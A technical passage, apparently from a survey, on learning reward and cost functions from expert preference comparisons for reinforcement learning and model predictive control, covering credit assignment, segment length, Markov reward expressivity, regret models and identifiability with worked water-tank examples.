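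Until such comparisons are available, the program needs another criterion for dividing a trajectory's reward among its steps. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) penalises large rewards and large changes from one step to the next. This spreads credit over neighbouring steps, which is reasonable for smooth driving but less so for a collision, where one moment may decide the expert's answer.

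Another option is to start with a hand-written reward and learn only a correction to it. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) note that a wrongly ranked pair can be corrected by raising the reward of the preferred run or lowering that of the other. Their method favours lowering, on the assumption that hand-written rewards usually go wrong by giving some behaviour too much reward. On a set of tasks with flawed hand-written rewards, it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, the researchers built in the assumption about how these rewards go wrong rather than learning it from the labels.

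### Short clips or whole runs

A whole run gives the program more steps among which to divide each answer. There is also a less obvious difficulty, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, analyse mathematically. They divide a run of H steps into m equal segments, and each segment receives a yes-or-no verdict whose probability follows the logistic curve. If no reward is larger than r_max in size, the total reward that any method must lose while learning grows in proportion to

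√m · exp( H·r_max / (2m) )

in the worst case. For 100 steps and a maximum reward of 0.1, this factor is 148 with one segment, 5.2 with ten segments and 10.5 with a hundred. The exponential appears because the logistic curve is nearly flat at extreme totals. If almost every verdict on a long run is "yes", a small improvement hardly changes the probability of that verdict. The √m works in the other direction, because a very short segment contains little evidence but its verdict is just as random.

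If the labels are noisy numerical totals instead, the number of segments hardly matters. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) had already found the same contrast for problems with a limited number of states. So whole runs are hard to learn from largely because each label is only a yes or a no. Comparisons are less affected than yes-or-no labels on single runs, because two long runs can both have extreme totals and still differ by little. But when one run is much better than the other, the label again gives little information about the size of the difference.

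People also judge short clips faster. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, and their contractors took three to five seconds per answer. The team collected about 100 times as many comparisons as earlier researchers who showed whole trajectories, but used less than ten times as much human time. Longer clips gave more information in total but less per frame. Single frames worked badly and would have required many more comparisons. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening, so the team chose roughly the shortest length that avoided this.

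In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) likewise find, in theory and in a small experiment, that segments can be too short as well as too long. People comparing segments also can't see what happens next. In their example, one robot moves towards its goal and another moves away, but their average distance from the goal is the same. People would prefer the first, but adding up rewards based on distance gives both clips the same total. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ask people to compare whole trajectories partly to avoid such problems, though this yields fewer and slower answers.

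### When labels on whole runs are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the extra data needed to learn from whole-run labels, rather than from a reward at each step, grows only polynomially with the number of steps. Researchers had long expected learning from whole-run labels to be fundamentally harder. The paper's method fits per-step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals, uses them to fill in the missing rewards, and runs an ordinary learning algorithm on the completed data.

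Ren and Xie calculated the power. Their theorem is about offline learning, in which the program has a fixed stock of recorded runs and can't try anything new. It assumes that:

- the aim is to maximise the expected sum of per-step rewards, each between 0 and 1;
- the runs are independent, come from one fixed controller, and each have a label that equals the total reward on average;
- the family of rewards that the program searches contains the true one;
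- the family of value functions can represent the long-term value of each controller the program considers, and remains adequate after a dynamic-programming update with any candidate reward;
- at every step, any state and input that the best controller reaches also occurs in the data, at least 1/C times as often.

Under these conditions, about H⁴C/ε² runs are enough to get within ε of the best possible total, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ren and Xie also prove that no method can improve on the fourth power of H in general. With a reward recorded at every step, the lower limit is H³/ε². Since the largest possible total grows with H, it is fairer to set ε as a fixed percentage of that total. Doubling the length of the runs then multiplies the number required by 4 with whole-run labels, compared with 2 in the per-step limit. The hard case used to prove the fourth-power limit has only one state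 at each step and no randomness in the dynamics, so the extra runs are needed purely because H rewards are compressed into one label.

The result extends to comparisons that follow the partial-return model. The bound appears to depend on H and C in the same way, but it has additional constants that describe the choice model over the whole range of possible totals. For long runs, those constants could be very large because the logistic curve is so flat when the two totals are far apart. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues.

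This theory makes labelling every step less necessary, but it gives more reason to assume that a trajectory's total reward is the sum of its step rewards. Without that assumption, learning can become impossible in practice. Ren and Xie consider a task that succeeds only if every step does. If the task has 20 steps and only one of two inputs works at each, a controller that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million runs, and all the failures have the same label. The theorem implies that, in the worst case, any method needs at least 262,144 runs to come within 1/8 of the best success rate.

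Dynamic programming would work well on this task if the program knew which steps had succeeded, because the probability of success can be multiplied step by step. The all-or-nothing label doesn't provide that information. An expert who could say which of two failed runs got further would provide much more information, so the result shows a problem with all-or-nothing judgements, not with every score that isn't a sum.

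### Training on segments and using single steps

The theorem assumes enough data and a suitable family of rewards. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) examine what happens with a few hundred comparisons. They point out that the usual procedure trains the learned function to rank whole segments but then relies on its values for single steps, which no label tested individually.

PAWS learns an advantage for each step, which measures how good an input is compared with the alternatives in the same state. As in the partial-return model, the sum over a segment, A, predicts the expert's choice. But PAWS uses only this sum to train the controller. The controller learns to imitate the recorded inputs, and every input in a segment has the same weight, exp(A/λ), where λ controls how selective the imitation is. With λ = 1, a segment with a sum of 2 counts 7.4 times as much as one with a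 sum of 0.

The researchers tested this on ten simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a door or pressing a button. The data came from four controllers of different quality, and a well-trained controller made the comparisons between segments of 64 steps. These are the average success rates:

| Weights computed from | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Whole segments, simple network | 51% | 78% |
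| Single steps, simple network | 40% | 67% |
| Whole segments, transformer | 52% | 78% |
| Single steps, transformer | 44% | 63% |

With the smaller dataset, imitating all the data without labels succeeded 46% of the time, so the single-step weights were worse than ignoring the expert. In another test, the researchers trained the transformer on 64-step segments but used shorter ones to update the controller. The success rate fell from 78% with 64 steps to 76% with 32, 70% with 16 and 64% with 8.

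Ten people also made 50 comparisons each on two of the tasks. PAWS opened the door in 86% of attempts, compared with 77% for the best competing method. On the button task, the difference was two percentage points, well within the margin of error.

These results are strong evidence against trusting individual step values learned from a small, fixed set of labels, but not against additive scores, since PAWS itself uses a sum. The test data also suited PAWS. Each segment came from a single controller, so its inputs tended to be all good or all bad, and weighting them equally did little harm. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to do better when a segment mixes good and bad inputs. Christiano and colleagues succeeded with single-step rewards, but they kept collecting labels on the current controller's behaviour, which gave them a chance to correct wrong values.

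### A drone that learns to fly loops

Merk and colleagues deal with unreliable step values in a different way, by estimating how unreliable they are. Their method, called REC, trains five networks to predict the reward at each step. The average of the five predictions is the estimated reward, and their spread s measures the uncertainty. For a clip, the method adds up the averages to get a total M and the squared spreads to get a variance S². The predicted probability of preferring the first clip is

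Φ( (M₁ − M₂) / √(S₁² + S₂²) )

where Φ is the Gaussian curve from the earlier section on labels. Where the networks disagree, the method adds a random bonus to the reward, which encourages the drone to try manoeuvres that the networks know little about.

Adding the squared spreads assumes that errors at different steps are independent. For 60 steps with a spread of 0.05 each, this gives a total spread of 0.39. If the errors were all in the same direction, as they might be in a clip of one continuous movement, the total spread would be 3.

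In the main experiment, a hand-written reward made 1,000 comparisons between simulated clips of 1.25 seconds. This shaped reward had terms for speed around the loop, straying from its plane and jerky commands. The researchers then measured how much of it each trained controller earned, averaged over three training runs:

| Training signal | Reward earned | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward itself | 432 ± 191 | 100% |
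| Comparisons, earlier method | 239 ± 158 | 55.2% |
| Comparisons, REC | 382 ± 81 | 88.4% |

The improvement from 55.2% to 88.4% is large, but with three training runs and such a wide spread, it could be due to luck. On a simulated walking task the results varied less, and the improvement was smaller, from 77% to 88%. The experiment shows that a per-step reward can be learned well enough to fly a difficult manoeuvre. It doesn't show whether people judge flights by adding up steps, because the labels in both tests came from a sum of per-step rewards, which made the partial-return model correct by construction.

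The researchers then replaced the formula with a person, who gave 1,000 answers. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The person had designed the shaped reward but agreed with it on only 60.7% of pairs, excluding ties. Merk and colleagues explain that people judge a manoeuvre as a whole, by its smoothness, timing and visual impression, which are hard to write as per-step terms.

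This may be true, but the disagreement shows only that one particular formula was poor. The reward REC learned from the human answers was also per-step, and the resulting controller flew loops on a real 220-gram drone. The drone also learned a vertical figure of eight with the same method and no hand-written reward. Testing whether the sum itself is the problem would require fitting a per-step reward and a whole-clip score to the same human answers and comparing their accuracy on new ones.

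### How MPC manages without step rewards

Reinforcement learning needs credit assignment because it usually has no model of the system. MPC does have one, and can calculate how each input affects the whole plan. Take the slow run in the tank as a first draft of a plan, with inputs −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125 and both weights at 1. The slope of the total score with respect to each input is

- first input: 0.5
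- second input: 0
- third input: −0.25

A solver that follows these slopes downhill will remove more water at the first step and less at the third. It needs only the total and the model to compute these slopes. The first slope, for example, includes the first input's effect on both later levels.

The calculation works the same way for a score that isn't a sum. If the score also subtracts 0.5 times the largest input in the plan, the slope for the first input, which is the largest, changes from 0.5 to 0 and the solver no longer increases it. Having several ways to divide the credit among steps is a problem in reinforcement learning, but it is harmless here as long as they all give the same total for every plan, not just for the recorded runs.

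The drawback is that MPC depends on the model, so an error in f makes the slopes wrong. A general trajectory score also applies only to trajectories of a fixed length. If Krupa and colleagues had fitted an unrestricted neural network to ten-step trajectories, it could not have scored a 15-step plan, and an engineer who wanted a longer horizon would have had to fit a new score. Their quadratic cost can cover the longer plan by adding five more terms.

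## Whether a judgement of a whole run can be split into steps

A quadratic cost extends easily to a longer plan because it adds a separate term for each step. An expert may not judge runs that way. For example, the rule "keep the largest force small" depends on all the steps together, so a sum over steps can rank runs differently from an expert who follows it.

### A rule about the largest input

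Suppose an expert compares two five-step runs and prefers the one with the smaller peak input. Run A uses an input of 1 at every step. Run B uses an input of 2 at the first step and 0 at the other four. The expert prefers A, but the sum of squared inputs is 5 for A and 4 for B, so a controller that minimises this sum would choose B.

A steeper cost corrects the mistake. If each step costs the cube of its input, A costs 5 and B costs 8. With ten steps instead of five, however, A costs 10 and B still costs 8, so the cube fails and the fourth power is needed. In general, N steps at 1 cost N and a single step at 2 costs 2^p, so the power p must be greater than log₂N. It must be much greater if the two peaks are close together:

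| Steps in the run | Smallest whole power, peaks of 1 and 2 | Smallest whole power, peaks of 1 and 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 17 |
| 10 | 4 | 25 |
| 100 | 7 | 49 |

With a power of 49, halving an input divides its cost by more than 500 trillion. The cost is almost flat for small inputs and extremely steep for large ones, which makes it hard to minimise.

For any one horizon, some per-step cost will rank the peaks correctly if the input has only a few possible settings, but no cost of the input alone will do so if the input can take any value, even for five steps. If a zero input has a cost of 0, a single step at a larger input must cost more than five steps at a smaller one, so any increase in the input must multiply its cost by more than five. With ten values between 1 and 2, an input of 2 must cost over 48 million times as much as an input of 1. Any number of values can fit between 1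 and 2, so no finite cost for an input of 2 is high enough.

A sum can't reproduce the expert's ties either. An expert who looks only at the peak is indifferent between the inputs 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2, 2, 0, 0, 0. A sum gives both runs the same score only if it scores an input of 2 the same as an input of 0. But then the first run would also tie with a run that uses no input, which the expert prefers. A sum that matches this preference therefore penalises the second large input, even though the expert doesn't mind it.

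### Orderings that no per-step reward can reproduce

The problem extends beyond peaks. A Markov reward is a per-step reward that depends only on the present step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study systems with finitely many states and inputs, and prove that for some of these systems and some orderings of the runs, no Markov reward gives totals in the required order.

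Some rankings of whole runs can't be reproduced by adding up rewards for the state and input at each step. Suppose a system has one state and two inputs, a and b, which switch on different pumps, and an engineer wants to share the wear between the pumps. Over two steps, the runs ab and ba should then rank above aa and bb. Ranking ab above aa requires b to earn more than a at the second step, but ranking ba above bb requires a to earn more than b at that same step. Discounting the second step doesn't help, because it shrinks both rewards by the same factor.

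A linear program can easily check whether a given ordering has a Markov reward. The total for a run is a linear function of the unknown rewards, so the ordering is a list of linear inequalities, and the program either finds rewards that satisfy them all or shows that none exist. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several systems without having one that works in all of them. To test how often a suitable reward is missing, they used small random systems, most with four states and three inputs, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable controllers for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of these sets had no reward that made exactly those controllers the best. Engineers don't choose their aims at random, though, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real tasks would lack a suitable reward.

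Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give an exact condition for when preferences between random mixtures of runs can be split into steps. They start from the standard axioms of expected utility, which include completeness, transitivity and consistency under mixing, and add one about time. In its simplest form, the added axiom covers a coin toss between two runs, one of which must begin with an extra step. The expert should not care which run gets the extra step.

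An expert who wants a low average peak cares which run gets the extra step. Suppose the gentle run has a peak input of 0, the rough run has a peak of 2, and the extra step has an input of 2. Adding the step to the rough run leaves the average peak at 1, while adding it to the gentle run raises the average to 2. The general form of the axiom allows a discount at each step on whatever follows, but this expert's preferences violate that form too.

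### Adding memory to the state

Bowling and colleagues also point out that the standard axioms alone guarantee a reward for each step if the reward may depend on the whole history. This reward is the change in the run's utility when the step is added. Under the peak rule, each step's penalty is the amount by which it raises the peak. With inputs of 1, 2 and 1, the penalties are 1, 1 and 0, which add up to the peak, 2.

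To calculate these costs, a controller needs one number in addition to the state, the largest input so far:

m(t+1) = max( m(t), |u(t)| ), with a step cost of max( 0, |u(t)| − m(t) )

If m becomes part of the state, the cost again depends only on the present step, and dynamic programming works. For settling time, the state must include two extra numbers, the current step and the last step at which the output was outside the band. If the output is outside at steps 0, 1, 2 and 5, those steps cost 1, 1, 1 and 3, which add up to a settling time of 6.

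This repair makes the problem larger. A program that stores one value for each of 100 water levels would need 2,000 values if it also had to distinguish 20 possible peaks. An expert who can't explain their choices can't say which part of the history to record. If nobody else knows, the only safe option is to record all of it, and ten steps with 20 possible inputs at each step have about 10 trillion possible histories.

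Storing the peak input so far also changes how MPC behaves. Once a run has included an input of 2, a controller that stores this peak can use inputs up to 2 again without further penalty. A controller that scores only the peak of its current plan penalises those inputs again at every step. The first behaviour is right if the expert judges the run by its peak alone, while the second is more cautious.

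A program can also learn what to remember. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) uses an LSTM, a neural network that updates a short list of numbers at each step. The reward at each step depends on the state, the input and this list, and these rewards add up to the run's score. In multiple-instance learning, each label belongs to a whole bag of items, and the program must infer what each item contributed. Here the bag is a run and the items are its steps.

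The method was tested on five simulated tasks. In one, an agent earns reward in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key, but the state contains only its position. When predicting the totals for new runs, an ordinary per-step reward had a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.39 for the best overall version of the new method. Controllers trained on that version came close to those trained with the true reward and the true hidden information, and did better on two tasks. Controllers that received the true reward but not the hidden information did poorly, so the controller needs access to the reward's memory as well as to the reward.

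The labels were numerical totals from a formula, which carry far more information than comparisons. The researchers also knew that two hidden numbers were enough for every task and set the memory size accordingly. An engineer learning from an expert would have to guess that size.

### Regret as an alternative to the partial return

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubt that people judge a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards in it. One of their examples compares two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the second, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because only the scrape incurs a penalty, but most people would probably prefer the second.

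They propose that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. As before, V(x) is the highest total reward obtainable from state x. If the dynamics are not random, a clip T that starts at x₀ and ends at x_N has

regret(T) = V(x₀) − ( R(T) + V(x_N) )

where R(T) is its partial return. A clip of ideal behaviour has a regret of zero. The model puts the regrets into the usual logistic formula, with lower regret better.

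The water tank shows the difference in a single step. With both weights at 1 and no limit on the length of the run, the best future total from level x is V(x) = −1.62x². Two clips start at a level of 1. The active clip removes half the deviation, and the idle clip does nothing. Their rewards are −1.25 and −1, so the partial-return model gives the active clip only a 44% chance of being preferred. But the active clip ends at 0.5, where V is −0.40, while the idle clip ends at 1, where V is −1.62. Their regrets are therefore 0.04 and 1, and the regret model gives the active clip a 72% chance.

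To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They taught the participants to drive a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

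On answers not used to set each model's scale, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.62 for the partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Even among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more. These results favour regret, although the regret model still predicted many answers poorly.

The researchers then used both models to learn rewards from the same answers. Both models always produced nearly optimal driving with about 180 or more answers, but the regret model did so more often with roughly 20 to 90. The researchers had chosen some of the pairs specifically to help the partial-return model, which did worse than random driving without them.

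This evidence comes from one grid world, where the researchers told everyone what each event was worth. Using regret also depends on the expert being able to recognise good behaviour, which is harder with an unfamiliar machine than with a van.

### When the two models agree

For some comparisons, the choice between partial return and regret makes no difference. The two models give identical probabilities if three conditions hold:

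- the dynamics are deterministic, so luck plays no part;
- both runs start from the same state;
- both runs end in terminal states, after which no more reward is possible.

The two values of V(x₀) then cancel and the final values are zero, so only the partial returns are left. Long runs of the tank that start from the same level nearly meet these conditions, because the tank ends close to its target and little future cost remains. The disagreement therefore matters more for clips of a second or two than for complete runs with a common start.

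Regret-based and partial-return answers also differ when a task can end early. Adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't affect a comparison of partial returns between clips of equal length. But if a task ends at a goal, changing the reward from −1 to +1 per step makes the best controller avoid the goal forever. Only regret-based answers distinguish these two rewards. MPC with a fixed horizon avoids the problem because every plan has the same number of steps.

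The regret of a clip is also a sum over steps, in which each step contributes the amount by which its input falls short of the best input in that state. The results from the delivery task are therefore evidence against one particular sum, but they don't rule out splitting people's judgements into steps. An expert who follows the peak rule is a problem for both models unless the state includes the peak.

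*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact to explain why the partial-return model works well in practice even if people judge by regret. In that case, the program fits the negative of each step's regret, known as the optimal advantage, and treats it as a reward. In every state the best input has an advantage of zero and all others have negative advantages, so a controller that maximises the total still behaves optimally. Errors in the fit can prevent this. For example, if they give a loop through several states a total slightly above zero, the controller may go round it forever.

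In the tank, the function learned this way would be the cost 2.62(u + 0.62x)². MPC minimising it over a one-step horizon would follow the LQR rule exactly. But this cost depends on the strength of the old pump. With a pump twice as strong, the controller would still choose u = −0.62x, and a level of 1 would become −0.24. The original cost, with both weights at 1 and a long horizon, would remove 83% of the deviation in one step without overshooting. A per-step function that predicts an expert's answers well can therefore fail on a new system.

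### How people remember a run

Memory may distort a judgement even if the expert means to add up the steps. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) raises the peak-end rule, a finding from psychology that people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. Suppose the steps of one run have penalties of 0, 6, 0 and 1, and the four steps of another have penalties of 2 each. The first run has the lower total, 7 against 8. But its worst and last steps average 3.5, against 2 for the second run, so an expert who judges by peak and end would choose the second.

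They also note that people think about what nearly happened, and that the first of two videos can influence how people see the second. They think the usual sum is popular because it is simple and mathematically convenient, not because there is good psychological evidence for it. In their experiments, they showed videos side by side, looped them and set no time limit to try to reduce the peak-end effect, but they did not measure whether this worked.

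The effect is probably less serious for controllers when the expert sees a line plot rather than a video, because a plot shows the whole run at once and leaves less to remember. An expert may give a jolt extra weight because it is memorable, or because one jolt can break a gearbox. A flexible score would learn the same preference in both cases, but an engineer would want to correct it only if it came from memory. Asking the expert to compare the same pair of runs both as videos and as plots would help to distinguish the two causes.

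### Weighted steps and longer memories

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, change both parts of the usual sum. The score of a clip is

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_N r_N

where the reward r_t depends on everything in the clip up to step t, and the weight w_t depends on the entire clip. A transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, learns both from comparisons. If every weight is 1 and the rewards ignore the past, the score is an ordinary partial return.

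The researchers themselves compared between 100 and 1,000 pairs of clips for each task. They then trained controllers on recorded data with three kinds of learned reward, one based on the LSTM of Early and colleagues. The table gives average scores, with the benchmark's own reward for comparison. The last row shows success rates in percent.

| Tasks | Benchmark reward | Per-step reward | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
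|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The method also taught a one-legged robot to do a double backflip from 300 comparisons, where a per-step reward failed. Memory is useful here because the state doesn't record how many times the robot has turned.

The maze results are harder to interpret because the new method also did well when the labels came from a formula that adds up ordinary per-step rewards. Some of its advantage must therefore come from the network or from a reward that is easier to learn from. The LSTM also uses the past, but it was only slightly better than the per-step reward in the mazes and was worse on the robot arm. Kim and colleagues use the weights only to predict comparisons. The controller learns from the unweighted rewards, so it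 doesn't maximise the score that the program fitted to the answers.

Still, on some of the easier tasks, such as hopping and walking, the per-step reward did worse with human labels than with labels from the formula. This could be because people didn't judge by adding up steps, or because they made mistakes that a formula wouldn't. One advantage of this comparison, which few other studies share, is that all three rewards were trained on the same human answers.

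### Scores built from minimums and maximums

A different kind of score comes from signal temporal logic, a language for writing requirements such as "the force always stays below 1" or "the robot eventually reaches region C". A run has a margin for each requirement, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, "eventually" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of two margins. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) multiplies the margins by positive weights learned from comparisons.

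Suppose that no input to the tank may exceed 1 in size and that the last recorded level must be below 0.3. The slow run has margins of 0.5 for its largest input and 0.05 for its last level. The fast run has margins of 0.1 and 0.29. With equal weights, each run's score is its smaller margin, which is 0.05 for the slow run and 0.1 for the fast one, so the fast run is better. If the margin for the level has a weight of 4, the scores become 0.2 and 0.1, and the slow run is better.

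A run with an input of 1.2 has a margin of −0.2 for the input, and multiplying this by a positive weight can't make it positive. Its score is therefore below that of any run that meets both requirements, whatever weights the program learns. This is the method's safety guarantee, and it holds even if the expert prefers the unsafe run. A weighted sum doesn't guarantee this, because a good enough value on one term can make up for a violation on another. But the guarantee covers only the requirements that the engineer has written down.

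Finding the weights that agree with the most comparisons is difficult because the weights multiply the margins inside the minimums and maximums. Karagulle and colleagues take logarithms, which turn the products into sums, and remove the parts of the calculation that can't affect the result. A standard solver for mixed-integer linear programs can then search for the weights.

The method was tested on Formula 1 races at Monza. Each run was one car's record over a race, and the finishing order supplied the comparisons. The formula covered starting position, lap times, the gap to the car ahead, pit stops and distance completed. The 2021, 2022 and 2024 races were used for training and the 2025 race for testing. The baseline tried 10,000 random sets of weights and kept the best.

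| Cars included | Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishers only | Random search | 86.7% | 82.5% |
| Finishers only | Solver | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| All cars | Random search | 81.2% | 78.8% |
| All cars | Solver | 85.3% | 85.3% |

The solver fitted the training races better, but this improved the prediction for 2025 only when the cars that dropped out were included. Its test accuracy for all cars fell to 64.7% without the lap times in the formula, so the result depends heavily on the formula the engineer writes. Race results are also not human preferences. The experiment shows that minimums and maximums can rank real recordings reasonably well, but it does not show that they do so better than a sum over steps, because the researchers did not make that comparison.

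Theory also allows more general scores. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, assume that the score is a weighted sum of d features of the whole run, which need not be sums over steps. The peak input could be one of them. In each round, the program tries two controllers and learns which run the expert prefers. If the dynamics are known, the total shortfall from the best controller over n rounds grows no faster than

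S · H · d · √n

apart from logarithmic factors and constants, where S is the number of states and H the length of a run. Four times as many rounds therefore halve the bound on the average shortfall per round. The best controller may need to remember the past, which makes the proof harder than for an ordinary sum.

This doesn't contradict Ren and Xie's result that learning can become impossible in practice when a run's score isn't a sum of per-step rewards. In their hard example, the program has to discover which inputs lead to success, while Pacchiano and colleagues give it the relevant features in advance. If someone supplies low-dimensional knowledge of this kind, it can replace the assumption that the score is a sum.

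### A quadratic score and a settling-time rule

In the second test by Krupa and colleagues, the expert's rule and the fitted score had different forms. The system was again three objects on springs. The rule ranked the run with the shorter settling time higher and broke ties in favor of the smaller peak force. A run counted as settled once the square root of the sum of the three squared positions stayed at or below 0.1. The fitted score was still a quadratic cost summed over 15 steps.

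A quadratic cost can approximate this rule because runs that settle quickly usually have small total deviations, but the two can disagree. Suppose the tank has the same band of 0.1. One run has levels of 1, 0.5, 0.05 and 0, and settles after two steps. Another has levels of 1, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.05, and settles after three. The rule ranks the first run higher, but its squared levels add up to 1.25, compared with 1.03 for the second. The deviation of 0.5 adds a lot to the sum of squares, while 0.11 adds little more than a level just inside the band would.

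The researchers again tested MPC from 200 new starting states, this time without any limit on the forces:

| Objective of the controller | Test accuracy | Median settling time | Longest settling time | Average peak force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 83.2% | 10 | 21 | 0.52 |
| Fitted to 20 pairs | 90.6% | 16 | over 30 | 0.51 |
| Fitted to 100 pairs | 93.6% | 9 | 14 | 3.21 |
| Fitted to 400 pairs | 94.8% | 9 | 17 | 2.38 |
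| Fitted to 1,000 pairs | 94.2% | 8 | 11 | 2.38 |

With 1,000 pairs, the longest settling time was about half that with random weights, and the median fell from 10 steps to 8, so the imitation is good enough to be useful. With only 20 pairs, the controller settled more slowly than with random weights, even though its score predicted more of the comparisons correctly. The faster control also needed more than four times the peak force, because under the rule, force matters only when settling times are equal.

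Even the best of these controllers was slower than the typical recorded run, which settled in 6 steps. The comparison is not quite fair, because the recorded runs came from LQR controllers, which look ahead without limit. These MPC controllers planned a fixed number of steps ahead, with no cost on the final state. Without the tie-break, the median fell to 5 steps.

The training accuracy suggests that the form of the score limited the fit. In the earlier test with a hidden quadratic cost, the fit to 1,000 pairs reproduced every training label. Here it reproduced 95.2% of them, although the labels contained no errors. If no quadratic cost can represent the rule, more labels would be unlikely to remove the remaining mistakes.

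Much of this error may come from using squares rather than from adding up steps. A per-step cost of 1 whenever the output is outside the band adds up to exactly the settling time, provided that the output stays inside once it has entered. The two differ only for runs that leave the band again. If the output is outside at steps 0, 1, 2 and 5, the sum is 4 and the settling time is 6. However, a cost that jumps at the edge of the band is not convex, so it would be much harder to minimise in MPC. Krupa and colleagues fitted neither this cost nor a score for the whole run to the same labels, so their test can't separate the two explanations.

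## Whether minimising the learned score gives runs the expert prefers

The settling-time test by Krupa and colleagues showed that a score can predict the expert's answers better than random weights do and still give slower control. Even a score that reproduces every answer the expert would give can lead to poor control, because the expert compares finished runs, while MPC chooses among plans.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

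If σ ranks every pair of trajectories as the expert does, then so does g(σ) for any increasing function g, such as the cube or the exponential. Adding a term that depends only on the starting state also preserves the ranking of runs with a common start, because the term cancels when they are compared. When the dynamics are deterministic, neither change affects which plan has the lowest score in MPC. Applying g may make that plan harder for the solver to find, though, since an increasing function can turn a convex score into a nonconvex one.

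The choice of g matters when outcomes are random and the controller minimises an average score. Suppose one input leads to a run with a score of 3, and another leads to a score of 0 or 5 with equal probability. The second input averages 2.5, so the controller chooses it. If we square the scores, the first input scores 9 and the second averages 12.5, so the controller chooses the first. Squaring doesn't change the order of the three possible runs. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that error-free comparisons give only this order, which isn't enough to determine the best input in a random environment.

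An expert who makes mistakes can provide more information than one who doesn't. If the answers follow the logistic model and we repeat each question often enough, we can estimate the gaps between scores as well as their order from the frequencies of the answers. The estimated gaps depend heavily on the assumed shape of the noise. If an expert prefers one run 399 times out of 400, the gap is 6 under the logistic model but only 4.8 under the Gaussian model with a spread of 1.7. Asking the expert to choose between the safe input and the gamble would be more direct.

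Multiplying the score by a positive number is also harmless only if the engineer learns the whole score. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues trained drivers for the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They used 1,429 comparisons based on lap times to learn one weight, the reward for progress along the track, and kept the others fixed. The usual cross-entropy loss gave a weight of 0.5, because pairs that the score ranked wrongly strongly counteracted the rest. A loss that levels off for such pairs gave 7.0. The average lap took 277.7 seconds with the smaller weight and 270.7 with the larger.

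### Costs that cancel over a complete run

Per-step costs can also be changed by potential shaping, which adds Φ(x(t+1)) − Φ(x(t)) to the cost of each step, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a run, these additions cancel except at the two ends, leaving Φ(x_N) − Φ(x₀). If all the runs start at the same state and finish at the target, every total changes by the same amount, so comparisons cannot reveal Φ. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for endless runs with discounting, where the term for the final state shrinks to zero.

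In the water tank, let the cost of a step be x² + u² plus c times the change in the squared level. The value of c doesn't affect comparisons between completed runs from the same start, but it does affect how a one-step controller acts. With c = 0 the controller never acts, with c = 1 it removes half the deviation at each step, and with c = −0.5 it doubles the deviation. The controller's behaviour depends less on c when the horizon is longer, and with five steps all three controllers remove about 62% of the deviation at each step.

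The engineer can also avoid the problem by collecting comparisons of runs that are as short as the plans and end at different levels, because the labels then depend on c. Krupa and colleagues gave their recordings the same length as their plans.

### Why the learned weights look different

The matrices Krupa and colleagues learned looked unlike the hidden ones partly because labels only narrow the range of possible weights, as the two answers about the tank did for q/r. With 24 weights, even 1,000 labels leave a region of possible values, and the fit returns one point in it.

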